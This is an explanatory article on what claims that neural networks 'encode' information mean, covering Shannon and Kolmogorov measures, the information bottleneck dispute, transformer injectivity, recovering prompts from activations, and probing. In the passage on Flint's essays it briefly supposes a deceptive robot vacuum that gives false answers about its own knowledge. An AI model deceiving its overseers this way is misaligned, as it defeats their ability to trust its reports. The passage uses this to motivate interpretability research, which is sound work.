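# What it means to say a trained neural network encodes information

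## Weights, activations and bits: the background

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of multiplying, adding and thresholding. An automatic training procedure chooses the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, so nobody decides in advance what any one weight is for. People still describe trained networks in terms of writing and storage. A linguist says that layer 12 encodes grammatical number (singular or plural), an engineer says that the weights store facts, and a lawyer says that the model contains a book.

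These sentences have the same shape but make quite different claims. The linguist's might be about BERT, a language model with twelve layers. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) examines how BERT gets the verb right in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", where "goes" has to agree with "boy" and not with the nearer word "keys". The information here is in a set of numbers that BERT computes while it processes this one sentence, and it is about whether "boy" is singular or plural. Changing "boy" to "boys" changes those numbers.

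The engineer's sentence is about the model's weights, which stay the same whatever text comes in, and what they encode about the world outside that text. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses the usual wording when it says that a language model's parameters (its weights) "encode vast relational knowledge". The same paper reviews evidence that a fact has no single location among the weights, so "store" is a looser word here than it is for a filing cabinet.

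The lawyer's sentence is also about the weights, but it concerns the exact wording of a particular text. A model could answer every question about a novel's plot without being able to reproduce a page of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers can get some models to output passages of some copyrighted works verbatim or nearly so, and takes this as evidence that the weights encode those passages in some form. Courts have split on the further question of whether the weights are a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

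### Weights, activations and training

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one value inside the network affects another. Each unit in a layer takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. Pythia-70M, a language model that researchers often study because it is small, has about 70 million weights. The weights stop changing when training ends, and people who download the model get them as a file.

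Activations, or hidden states, are the numbers that the units produce for one particular input. In BERT each token of a sentence (a word or a piece of one) has 768 activations at every layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, have a compact notation that keeps the two kinds of number apart. They write θ for the weights and a⁽ˡ⁾ for the activations at layer l, and then

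a⁽ˡ⁾ = f_θ⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

Each layer's activations a are a function of the previous layer's, and the weights θ determine that function. The input is a⁽⁰⁾. A new input changes the activations but not the weights.

Training finds θ, typically starting from random weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It then repeats this with more examples. The desired output is the next token of a text for most language models and a word masked in the input for BERT. A sentence affects the network only through these small adjustments to weights that many other sentences also change, and no step copies it into a slot reserved for it.

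The same fact can influence a language model's answer through either the weights or the activations. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and gave them to Qwen3 models in two ways. In one condition, they trained the model further on the fact and then asked questions that did not state it, so any effect of the training had to lie in the altered weights. In the other, they left the weights unchanged and put the fact in the prompt before the question, so that it influenced the answer through the activations. Under lenient marking, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact in the prompt and 91% with it. To tell whether the fact behind a correct answer came from the weights or the activations, one has to know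 what was in the prompt.

### Measuring information

Researchers usually measure how much information one thing carries about another with the theory Claude Shannon published in 1948, which rests on correlation. Smoke above a forest carries information about fire because anyone who sees the smoke can predict the fire, even if nobody produced the smoke as a signal. Tree rings, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007), carry information about the tree's past that scientists use but the tree does not. Information in this correlational sense cannot be false, whereas semantic information has content that can be true or false. Shannon deliberately left meaning out because, as he put it in a passage quoted in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008), the semantic aspects of communication are "irrelevant to the engineering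 problem".

The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. Entropy also has a practical reading. The best code for the outcomes of X needs, on average, at least H(X) binary digits per outcome and at most one more than that.

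Mutual information measures how much knowledge of one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If an unseen subject is singular or plural with equal probability, a verb that is always "goes" or "go" gives 1 bit about it, and a verb that is always "went" gives none. The measure is symmetric. The verb carries exactly as much information about the subject as the subject carries about the verb, so mutual information cannot tell anyone which of the two is *about* the other.

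Processing cannot add to this quantity. For any function T,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y)),

a result known as the data processing inequality. A black-and-white copy of a colour photograph, for example, cannot hold more information about the colours of the scene than the photograph did, whatever software runs on it afterwards. The consequence for networks is easy to overlook. Each layer of BERT computes its activations from those of the layer before, so the activations of layer 12, taken together, hold no more Shannon information about the sentence than those of layer 1. If "layer 12 encodes number" reports an achievement of the network, the achievement has to be something other than a gain in mutual information.

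Entropy is defined for a source with known probabilities, so it is hard to apply to a single object. Andrey Kolmogorov remarked that the probabilistic definition suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that he could not see how to apply it to a novel. A source that can send only one of two novels has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long the novels are. Kolmogorov's alternative, now called Kolmogorov complexity, is defined for an individual object x as K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, essentially the number one million (about 29 bits in a suitable code) and a fixed instruction to print that many zeros. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which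 is the same for every x. A more serious drawback is that no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice people use an upper bound, such as the size of a compressed file.

Both theories also ignore the effort needed to get at the information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and that the results can then look absurd. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from the rules of its games and from playing against itself, without human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short to write down, so by either theory its large set of weights contains almost no information, although it plays at a superhuman level. This is mathematically correct, because an observer with unlimited time could recompute the weights from the rules and the algorithm. But every real observer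 has limited time, so the effort that both theories ignore matters in practice.

### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these quantities come apart. Three independent fair bits, a, b and c, enter it. It has two hidden units, h = 2a + b and g = c. The output is 1 when h is at least 2, and 0 otherwise; the weight from g to the output is zero. Since c goes only to g, four rows cover everything that happens on the way to the output:

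| a | b | h = 2a + b | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The weights here are 2 from a to h, 1 from b to h, 1 from c to g, 1 from h to the output and 0 from g to the output. They are the same for all eight possible inputs. The activations are the values of h and g, which vary with the input. For example, the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 gives h = 2 and g = 1.

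Every input produces a different pair (h, g), so the pair determines all three bits. The hidden state has an entropy of 3 bits and carries 1 bit about each of a, b and c. The output carries 1 bit about a and none about b or c, a loss that the data processing inequality allows.

The hidden layer therefore has the same mutual information with each of the three inputs, but a reader limited to simple operations cannot recover all three equally well. Suppose the reader may only multiply h and g by two constants, add the products and compare the sum with a cut-off. This is a linear threshold, and the probes that researchers train to predict a property from activations often take this form. It recovers a perfectly from h, with a cut-off between 1 and 2, and c perfectly from g, but it cannot recover b. As h rises from 0 to 3, b takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, so no single cut-off separates the zeros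 from the ones. Including g does not help, because g is independent of b. The best linear threshold gets b right on six of the eight inputs.

The three bits also differ in how they affect the output. Flipping a always flips the output. Flipping b moves h between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, which never crosses the cut-off, so the output stays the same. Flipping c changes g, but g has a zero weight, so c has no effect on the output even though it is as easy to read off the hidden layer as a.

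Real networks seem to have idle bits like c. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used a tool that rewrites activations as a short list of active "features", and looked for the features that are active on plural nouns in Pythia-70M. When they removed plural features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park", the model switched to singular verbs. But some of the features they found on plural nouns had no effect on the verb when altered. The parallel with c is loose, because a feature that doesn't affect the verb may affect some other word, whereas the zero weight in the toy network shows that c has no other role.

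### Four aspects and three levels

Several disciplines have independently noticed differences like those among the toy network's bits. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, compares what their fields mean by calling an internal state a "representation" and separates four aspects. A state *carries information* about something when it depends on it statistically. The information is *useful* when it bears on the system's goals. A rat searching a maze for food needs to know where it is, but can generally do without knowing the texture of the walls. The information is in a *usable format* when later processes could read it. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but they need a good deal of processing before a simple reader could extract it. The information is *actually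 used* when the state has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

If the toy network's task is to report a, then a has all four properties. The hidden layer carries c in a usable format, but c is useless for the task and the network does not use it. The hidden layer also carries b, but b has none of the other three properties. Usefulness depends on the task, so if the task were to report b, b would become useful without any change in h. Whether a format is usable depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues note that an encrypted file could count as representing its contents only for someone who has the key and the means to decrypt it.

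They use the four aspects to define three levels of claims about representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Level 2 also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could use, or both. Level 3 applies the word only to states that have downstream effects. The hidden layer of the toy network represents a, b and c at Level 1 and only a at Level 3. Whether it represents c at Level 2 depends on whether one requires relevance to the system's goals or accepts a usable format as enough.

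At level 2, layer 12 can improve on earlier layers, which the data processing inequality seemed to rule out. Suppose we add a layer to the toy network with three units, u, v and w, which output 1 when h is at least 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Then u − v + w equals b for every input, so a linear threshold can now read b without error. The network holds no more Shannon information about b than before, but a limited reader can extract more of it. Baker and colleagues see this as a reason for visual systems, biological or artificial, to have many layers, which reformat the information that the early layers already carry.

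The paper describes later levels as "not necessarily more correct" than earlier ones. Each level suits some questions and excludes others. Level 1 cannot account for misrepresentation, because a correlation cannot be mistaken. Level 3 excludes a phrase in a foreign language that someone has learned by sound and will understand only next year. The paper advises computer scientists to say which level they mean. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) also distinguishes four relations between features of the world, neural responses and their downstream effects, and defines them in information-theoretic terms.

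Baker and colleagues have states such as activations in mind, but weights can also carry information that a model fails to use when answering questions. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then tested them again on the earlier ones. In 54 cases, a model that had learned a fact from repeated statements now failed every question about it. Yet the log-probability it assigned to a sentence stating the fact had kept, in the median case, 69% of the rise from the original training, so a trace of the fact was still in the weights.

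Researchers do not always make clear which claim they are making. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to place themselves on the three levels twice, once for how they think about representations and once for how they use the term in print. Nobody placed their published usage at a higher level than their thinking. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of networks, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half used wording that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. A typical example was "encodes", which authors often use informally to mean "is decodable from". The figure is rough because language models did most of the classifying and agreed with one another only moderately. The study also measured only the wording of the claims, not the soundness of the results.

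## What activations carry about the input

The weakest claim one can make about layer 12 of BERT is that its activations carry information about the input sentence in Shannon's correlational sense. Shannon built his theory for messages sent over communication lines, but it also applies literally to the inside of a neural network. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) defines mutual information for any two random variables with a joint distribution. If we draw sentences at random from some collection and run BERT on each, the sentence and its layer 12 activations have a joint distribution.

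The amount of information measured depends on several choices, starting with the set of inputs, so a figure in bits is incomplete without a description of those inputs. When a, b and c were independent fair bits, the output of the toy network carried no information about c. If we feed the same network only inputs in which c equals a, its output carries 1 bit about c, although no weight has changed. If c is always 1, nothing in the network carries any information about it, because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

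The activations also need a stated precision. A layer's output could mean 768 real numbers with infinite precision, the 16-bit numbers that a chip holds, or those numbers rounded to thirty levels, and any of these could have random noise added. Each version is a different variable. In many applications of Shannon's theory, the choice between them changes the answer only a little, but for neural networks it can determine the answer.

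### The problem of determinism

After training, a network normally computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. Someone who knows the input X has no uncertainty about the activations T, so H(T|X) = 0. For inputs from a discrete set, this gives

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations T also determine the input X, so H(T) = H(X). The layer then carries all the information in the input, whatever its weights are.

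With continuous inputs, the mutual information between input and activation can be infinite. Suppose x is a random real number between 0 and 1 and a unit outputs x/2. Reading the output precisely enough to fix the first ten binary digits of x gives 10 bits about x, and fixing a thousand digits gives 1,000 bits. Because x has infinitely many digits, a more precise reading can always give more bits.

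*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that when every unit in a network applies a strictly increasing function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs and equal to the input's entropy, H(X), for discrete ones. The discrete result has exceptions, but they form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random have probability zero of being among them. Even a layer with very few units loses nothing, because arbitrarily small differences in their values can distinguish the inputs. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) calls the standard measure "degenerate" for this reason.

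The same problem arises for properties of the input. If each layer's activations identify the sentence, they also identify everything the sentence determines, including whether its subject is singular or plural. Every layer then carries the full 1 bit about grammatical number, even in an untrained network with random weights. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how the information is arranged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby observe that, for a finite set of inputs, randomly permuting the inputs leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one.

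### The information bottleneck dispute

A well-known attempt to explain deep learning ran into this problem. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer of a network as a point with two coordinates, its information about the input, I(X;T), and its information about the correct label, I(T;Y). They suggested that training moves the layers towards the best available trade-off, known as the information bottleneck, which minimises

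I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β sets how much weight a bit about the label gets relative to a bit about the input. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs needs at most 1 bit about the label, and on this view a good layer discards most of the information it receives about details such as sofas and lighting.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on small tanh networks with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each input was one of the 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, so the input's entropy was 12 bits. To calculate the mutual information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into thirty equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell in. They repeated the calculation for 50 random initialisations. At first the layers gained information about the label. Then, for most of the training, they slowly lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv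 and Tishby attributed this "compression" to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. They believed compression was largely why deep networks do well on examples they have not seen.

But the true mutual information in such a network is 12 bits at every layer throughout training, apart from the measure-zero exceptions. It cannot fall. What fell was the information left after binning, and a single tanh unit is enough to show how. Suppose the input x is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and the unit outputs tanh(wx), where w is its weight:

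| Weight w | Outputs for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | True information | Information after binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291, 0.380 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |

With thirty bins, each bin is about 0.067 wide. At the smallest weight, all four outputs fall into one bin. At the middle weight, they fall into four different bins, and at the largest weight, the last three are close together near the upper limit of tanh. Weights often grow during training, so the binned information estimate can rise and then fall even though the unit always gives different inputs different outputs. A linear unit's outputs, w, 2w, 3w and 4w, keep moving apart as w grows, so the later fall does not occur.

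Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found this pattern in full networks. Under binning, tanh networks showed a compression phase, but linear networks and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, did not. In the abstract of a later version, they report that they also reproduced the compression with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step and so lacks the batch randomness proposed as the cause. Part of the original intuition survived in modified form. When some of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did compress that part, but they did so while fitting the labels, and their total information about the input could rise at the same time.

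To find out what the binned figure had been measuring, Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins in the original network, and the curves flattened towards the full 12 bits. They also built networks in which every hidden unit adds a little Gaussian noise to its output. Inputs whose activations differ by less than the noise are then hard to tell apart, for the later layers as well as for the researcher, so the mutual information is finite and depends on the weights. The noise did little harm to accuracy. A network for recognising handwritten digits made 50 errors on average without noise and 51 with a moderate amount.

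In the noisy version of the original tanh network, information about the input rose and fell. It fell when the activations for inputs with the same label formed tight clusters, because the noise then made those inputs hard to tell apart. The binned estimate for ordinary networks tracks the same clustering. The early experiments had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the activations but described it as a loss of information, which could not have occurred in those networks. Goldfeld and colleagues also saw compression in a noisy linear network, so the flattening of the tanh curve is not its only cause. Compression seems only weakly linked to good performance. When they constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, the compression vanished and accuracy on new examples rose from 97% to 98%.

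The amount of noise still matters. In a single noisy tanh unit, Goldfeld and colleagues found that with little noise, the information rose and then dropped in steps as inputs merged. With more noise it only rose, because the inputs that would later merge had been indistinguishable from the start. A review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), stresses the difference between noise that is part of the network's operation and noise or binning that belongs only to the measurement. In the second case, a figure in bits depends on how the observer chose to measure as well as on the network.

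Achille and colleagues instead imagine adding as much noise to the weights as the task tolerates, and count only the information about the input that survives in the activations. They call this effective information. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) use quantised networks, whose activations can take only finitely many values, so the mutual information can be calculated exactly instead of estimated.

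Later measurements haven't settled when compression happens. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network, using an estimator that doesn't rely on bins. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), which uses noisy layers and another estimator, reports no clear large-scale compression phase but finds smaller phases, whose number seems to vary from layer to layer. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reviews several more estimators and cites work in which the timing of compression depended on the initial weights. A claim that a layer has "lost" information about its input therefore means little without the noise level and estimation method.

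### Why different prompts give different activations

Language models take text, which is discrete, so for them the question is whether two different prompts can ever produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost surely does not happen. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. The result holds even though nearly all current language models are transformers, and some components of a transformer discard distinctions. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of activations, so adding the same amount to every number in the list does not change the result.

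Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2, in which the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Write r(s;θ) for the final activations at the last token of prompt s, given weights θ. Draw the initial weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number of steps T, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

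s ≠ s′ implies r(s;θ_T) ≠ r(s′;θ_T)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The proof treats the prompt as fixed and the weights as variable. Each activation is then a function of the weights, built from sums, products, exponentials and similar operations. These operations are all real-analytic, and so is the activation, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, if a model had one weight w and two prompts produced the activations w and w², the activations would be equal only where their difference is zero, at w = 0 and w = 1.

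Now take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final activations,

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. Since h is real-analytic, they collide either for all weights or only on a set of weights with measure zero. One setting of the weights that keeps the prompts apart rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues show how to build one. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, it is enough to disable the rest of the network, so that the final activations record only the last token and its position. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, one can set an attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, to draw almost entirely on the first place where they differ.

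With random initial weights, this pair therefore collides with probability zero. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, and hence finitely many pairs, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

After training, the weights still avoid collisions with probability one. Each step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss (the error that training reduces) and η is the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and outside a set of measure zero it is locally invertible. It can stretch or bend a small region of weight space, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any. If the weights had a probability density before the step, they still have one after it, so the probability of a collision remains zero. The same argument applies to every further step and any choice of training batches.

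Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge limits to the theorem. Collisions can be created deliberately, for instance by giving two words in the vocabulary identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the network's input). Rounding the numbers also breaks the smoothness that the proof needs. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between activations either, so two prompts could have final activations that first differ in the hundredth decimal place.

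The experiments therefore matter as much as the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared the final activations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, in six language models. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations and compared all the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model and no collisions. They also found none when they stored each weight in only 4 or 8 bits.

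Taken at face value, the theorem implies that the final activations contain the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something in them, it cannot be because the information is missing. But this also makes a successful probe less impressive. The theorem already holds for the random initial weights, so the presence of the information is no evidence that the model has learned anything.

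### Recovering the prompt

An injective function has an inverse, but the inverse may be very hard to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at every token. It works from left to right, running the model on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate for the next one, until a candidate reproduces the observed activations. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V words, this takes at most T × V trials, and a search guided by gradients needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores such activations is in effect storing the user's text and should have the same data-protection duties.

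Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied the same task on GPT-2 with a different search method, which commits to a token only after a long optimisation. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly in its standard setting, and 97.5% when it ran longer and checked more candidates. It failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens, and recovered content words almost perfectly. The original algorithm recovered every prompt in their comparison, so the errors came from the search and not from information missing in the activations.

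Both methods use the activations at every token. The theorem is stronger, since by it the last token's activations are enough on their own, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of inverting those to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a transformer to predict the next token, froze its weights, and then trained a second network to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the last token's activations. The second network got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% when an untrained transformer replaced the trained one.

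The result changed when Badger trained the first network to reproduce its input instead of predicting the next token. A fresh decoder then recovered 33.5% of the tokens from a transformer and 77% from another architecture, the masked mixer. Badger argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training on that task doesn't reward keeping a complete record of the input.

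Badger concludes that language models keep "relatively little" input information in these activations. This is compatible with the theorem because the two results use different notions of invertibility, which Badger's paper distinguishes. A model is almost always invertible in the sense that each input from a finite collection gets its own output. It may still not be invertible in the sense that someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, which Badger sets at about 96 hours on one type of graphics processor. The 5% therefore measures what a particular decoder could learn to extract with a particular amount of computing. It estimates usable information, so Shannon information could still be at its maximum.

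### Counting the states

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and computers do not have them. GPT-2 Small represents the last token by 768 activations. If each is a 16-bit number, the whole list has

768 × 16 = 12,288 bits,

and can be in at most 2^12,288 different states. The model accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. To specify an arbitrary prompt of that length takes

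1,024 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15,990 bits.

There are more prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state. On average, at least 2^3,700 full-length prompts share each one. Collisions become unavoidable at 787 tokens, whatever the weights are. At 32 bits per activation, the list can hold 24,576 bits, which is enough for every prompt to have its own state, though some prompts may still share one.

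None of this contradicts the experiments. Nearly all of those prompts are random strings of tokens that nobody would write, and 100,000 samples of real text are a tiny share of the total. Ordinary text is also much more predictable than random tokens. If it took 4 bits per token to specify, a text of 1,024 tokens would need about 4,100 bits, which fits easily in one state. Whether a state stored at 16-bit precision can identify its prompt therefore depends on which prompts are allowed, just as mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs. The count doesn't rule out the recovery algorithms either, because they use the activations at every token, which come to more than 12 million bits for a full-length prompt.

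Limited capacity does not explain Badger's result either. Encoding an input of 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 8,000 takes at most about 6,640 bits, and the transformer's 512 activations could hold 8,192 bits even at 16 bits each.

### The casing, the rock and the camera

If every layer of every transformer carries nearly everything about its prompt, then carrying information is very easy. Physical objects acquire information just as easily. In the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asked what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to build up in some region of a closed system. Flint's reason was practical. If a robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a detailed understanding of human psychology, its owner might want to find that out by inspecting its insides, since a deceptive machine could give false answers.

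One candidate definition is that a region gains knowledge when its mutual information with its surroundings increases. Flint tests it on a computer that scans a shipping container with a camera, finds a certain object and stores its position in memory. The computer's mutual information with the object's position increases, as it should. But light from the object also strikes the computer's casing, dislodging electrons and breaking chemical bonds. Over time these traces also come to depend on the object's position, so by this definition the casing may have as much knowledge of that position as the computer does. Flint's opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, gives a larger-scale example, in which a rock orbiting the Earth acquires enormous mutual information with human affairs from the light that reaches its surface.

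Ignoring microscopic traces excludes the casing and the rock, but it does not separate recording from modeling. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint counts only states like the ones and zeros of a computer's memory, whose next values one can predict without knowing what each electron is doing. A computer that merely stores every camera image still has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that uses the images to build a model of them. If the second computer discards the images and keeps the model, its mutual information can only stay the same or fall, by the data processing inequality. Yet the owner of the vacuum cleaner would worry far more about a model of human psychology than about a folder of videos.

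Flint also considers a definition in which an entity has knowledge to the extent that its actions become finely tuned to its environment. The counterexample is a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. Flint thinks the crew accumulated knowledge that was then lost, but this definition implies they never had any. One commenter, Pattern, did not see much of a problem, because the ship acquired information and the information was then lost.

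Another commenter, duck_master, defended mutual information and accepted that the rock contains knowledge of human affairs, because someone who examined it atom by atom for long enough could learn about them, though not someone who could examine only its visible cracks and rough chemical make-up. As with the small bins, whether the rock contains the knowledge depends on how precisely it is described. When a third commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, duck_master replied that an object can lack knowledge of a fact if it has no relationship with that fact.

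That answer is consistent and gives the word "knowledge" a clear meaning. But Flint pointed out that it does not help with the vacuum cleaner, because the machine's videos may already contain enough data to work out human psychology. Flint wanted a term for information that is also ready for use. duck_master then proposed that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough, and gave the example of a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes (scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse) of what it observes. Flint doubted that simplicity was the deciding factor. Notches on wood that record the moon's position each night are a very simple representation, but they do not give a reader what a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does.

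Chloe Thompson suggested replacing Shannon's measure of information with Kolmogorov's. The knowledge that a region r contains about x would then be K(x) − K(x|r), the number of bits by which r shortens the shortest program that outputs x. This measure would apply even to a single object, such as an inscribed rock from space. But Thompson soon withdrew it as a measure of how accessible the information is, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run.

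## What a limited reader can extract from activations

Flint was looking for a term for information that is ready for use. By then, language researchers had spent several years measuring something close to it with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. They probed the layers of language models for parts of speech, sentence structure and sentence length. Probes are still among the most widely used tools for looking inside networks, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

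### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 12 of BERT encodes grammatical number. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences and labels the subject of each as singular or plural, then runs BERT on every sentence, without changing its weights, and saves the layer's 768 activations at one token, such as the subject noun. The researcher trains a classifier on the activations from most of the sentences and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each activation by its own learned constant, adds up the products and one more constant, and turns the sum z into a probability of "plural" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

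The score can be accuracy, the share of test sentences the probe gets right, or log loss, which also depends on the probe's confidence. If the probe gives the correct answer probability p, its loss on that sentence is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0.15 bits when p = 0.9 and 1 bit when p = 0.5. If half the subjects are plural, a probe that ignores the activations can do no better than an average loss of 1 bit per sentence. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits has extracted about 0.8 bits of information about number, so the activations must carry at least that much.

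### What the sentence already contained

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, followed this reasoning to an awkward conclusion. Let T be the property, R the activations and H_q(T|R) the average loss of a probe q. Then

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

and the gap between the two sides is the probe's own error. Anyone who wants to know the mutual information should therefore use the best probe available, however complicated it is. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple, so that they find structure in the activations instead of learning the task themselves.

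The awkward part is that we already know the mutual information. If no two sentences S produce the same activations, some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence from them. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The activations hold exactly as much information, in Shannon's sense, about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does, so a successful probe finds no information that wasn't already in the text. Pimentel and colleagues make this argument under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT", and conclude that perfect probes would teach us about language but nothing about the network. They assume that no two sentences produce the same activations, which they consider a mild assumption, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved the equivalent for decoder-only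 transformers.

They still trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, and for comparison on fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Part-of-speech tags in English had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe 0.39. In Turkish, however, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe only 0.23, and BERT did worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages. On the grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, BERT did better in every language, but by no more than 12% of the entropy.

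The Turkish result cannot be true of mutual information. BERT's activations at a word determine which word it is, and the word determines its fastText vector, so fastText cannot carry more information than BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the limited training data, which in Turkish was about 38,000 tagged words. Their figures partly measured how hard the information was to extract. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but did not attempt one.

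### Usable information

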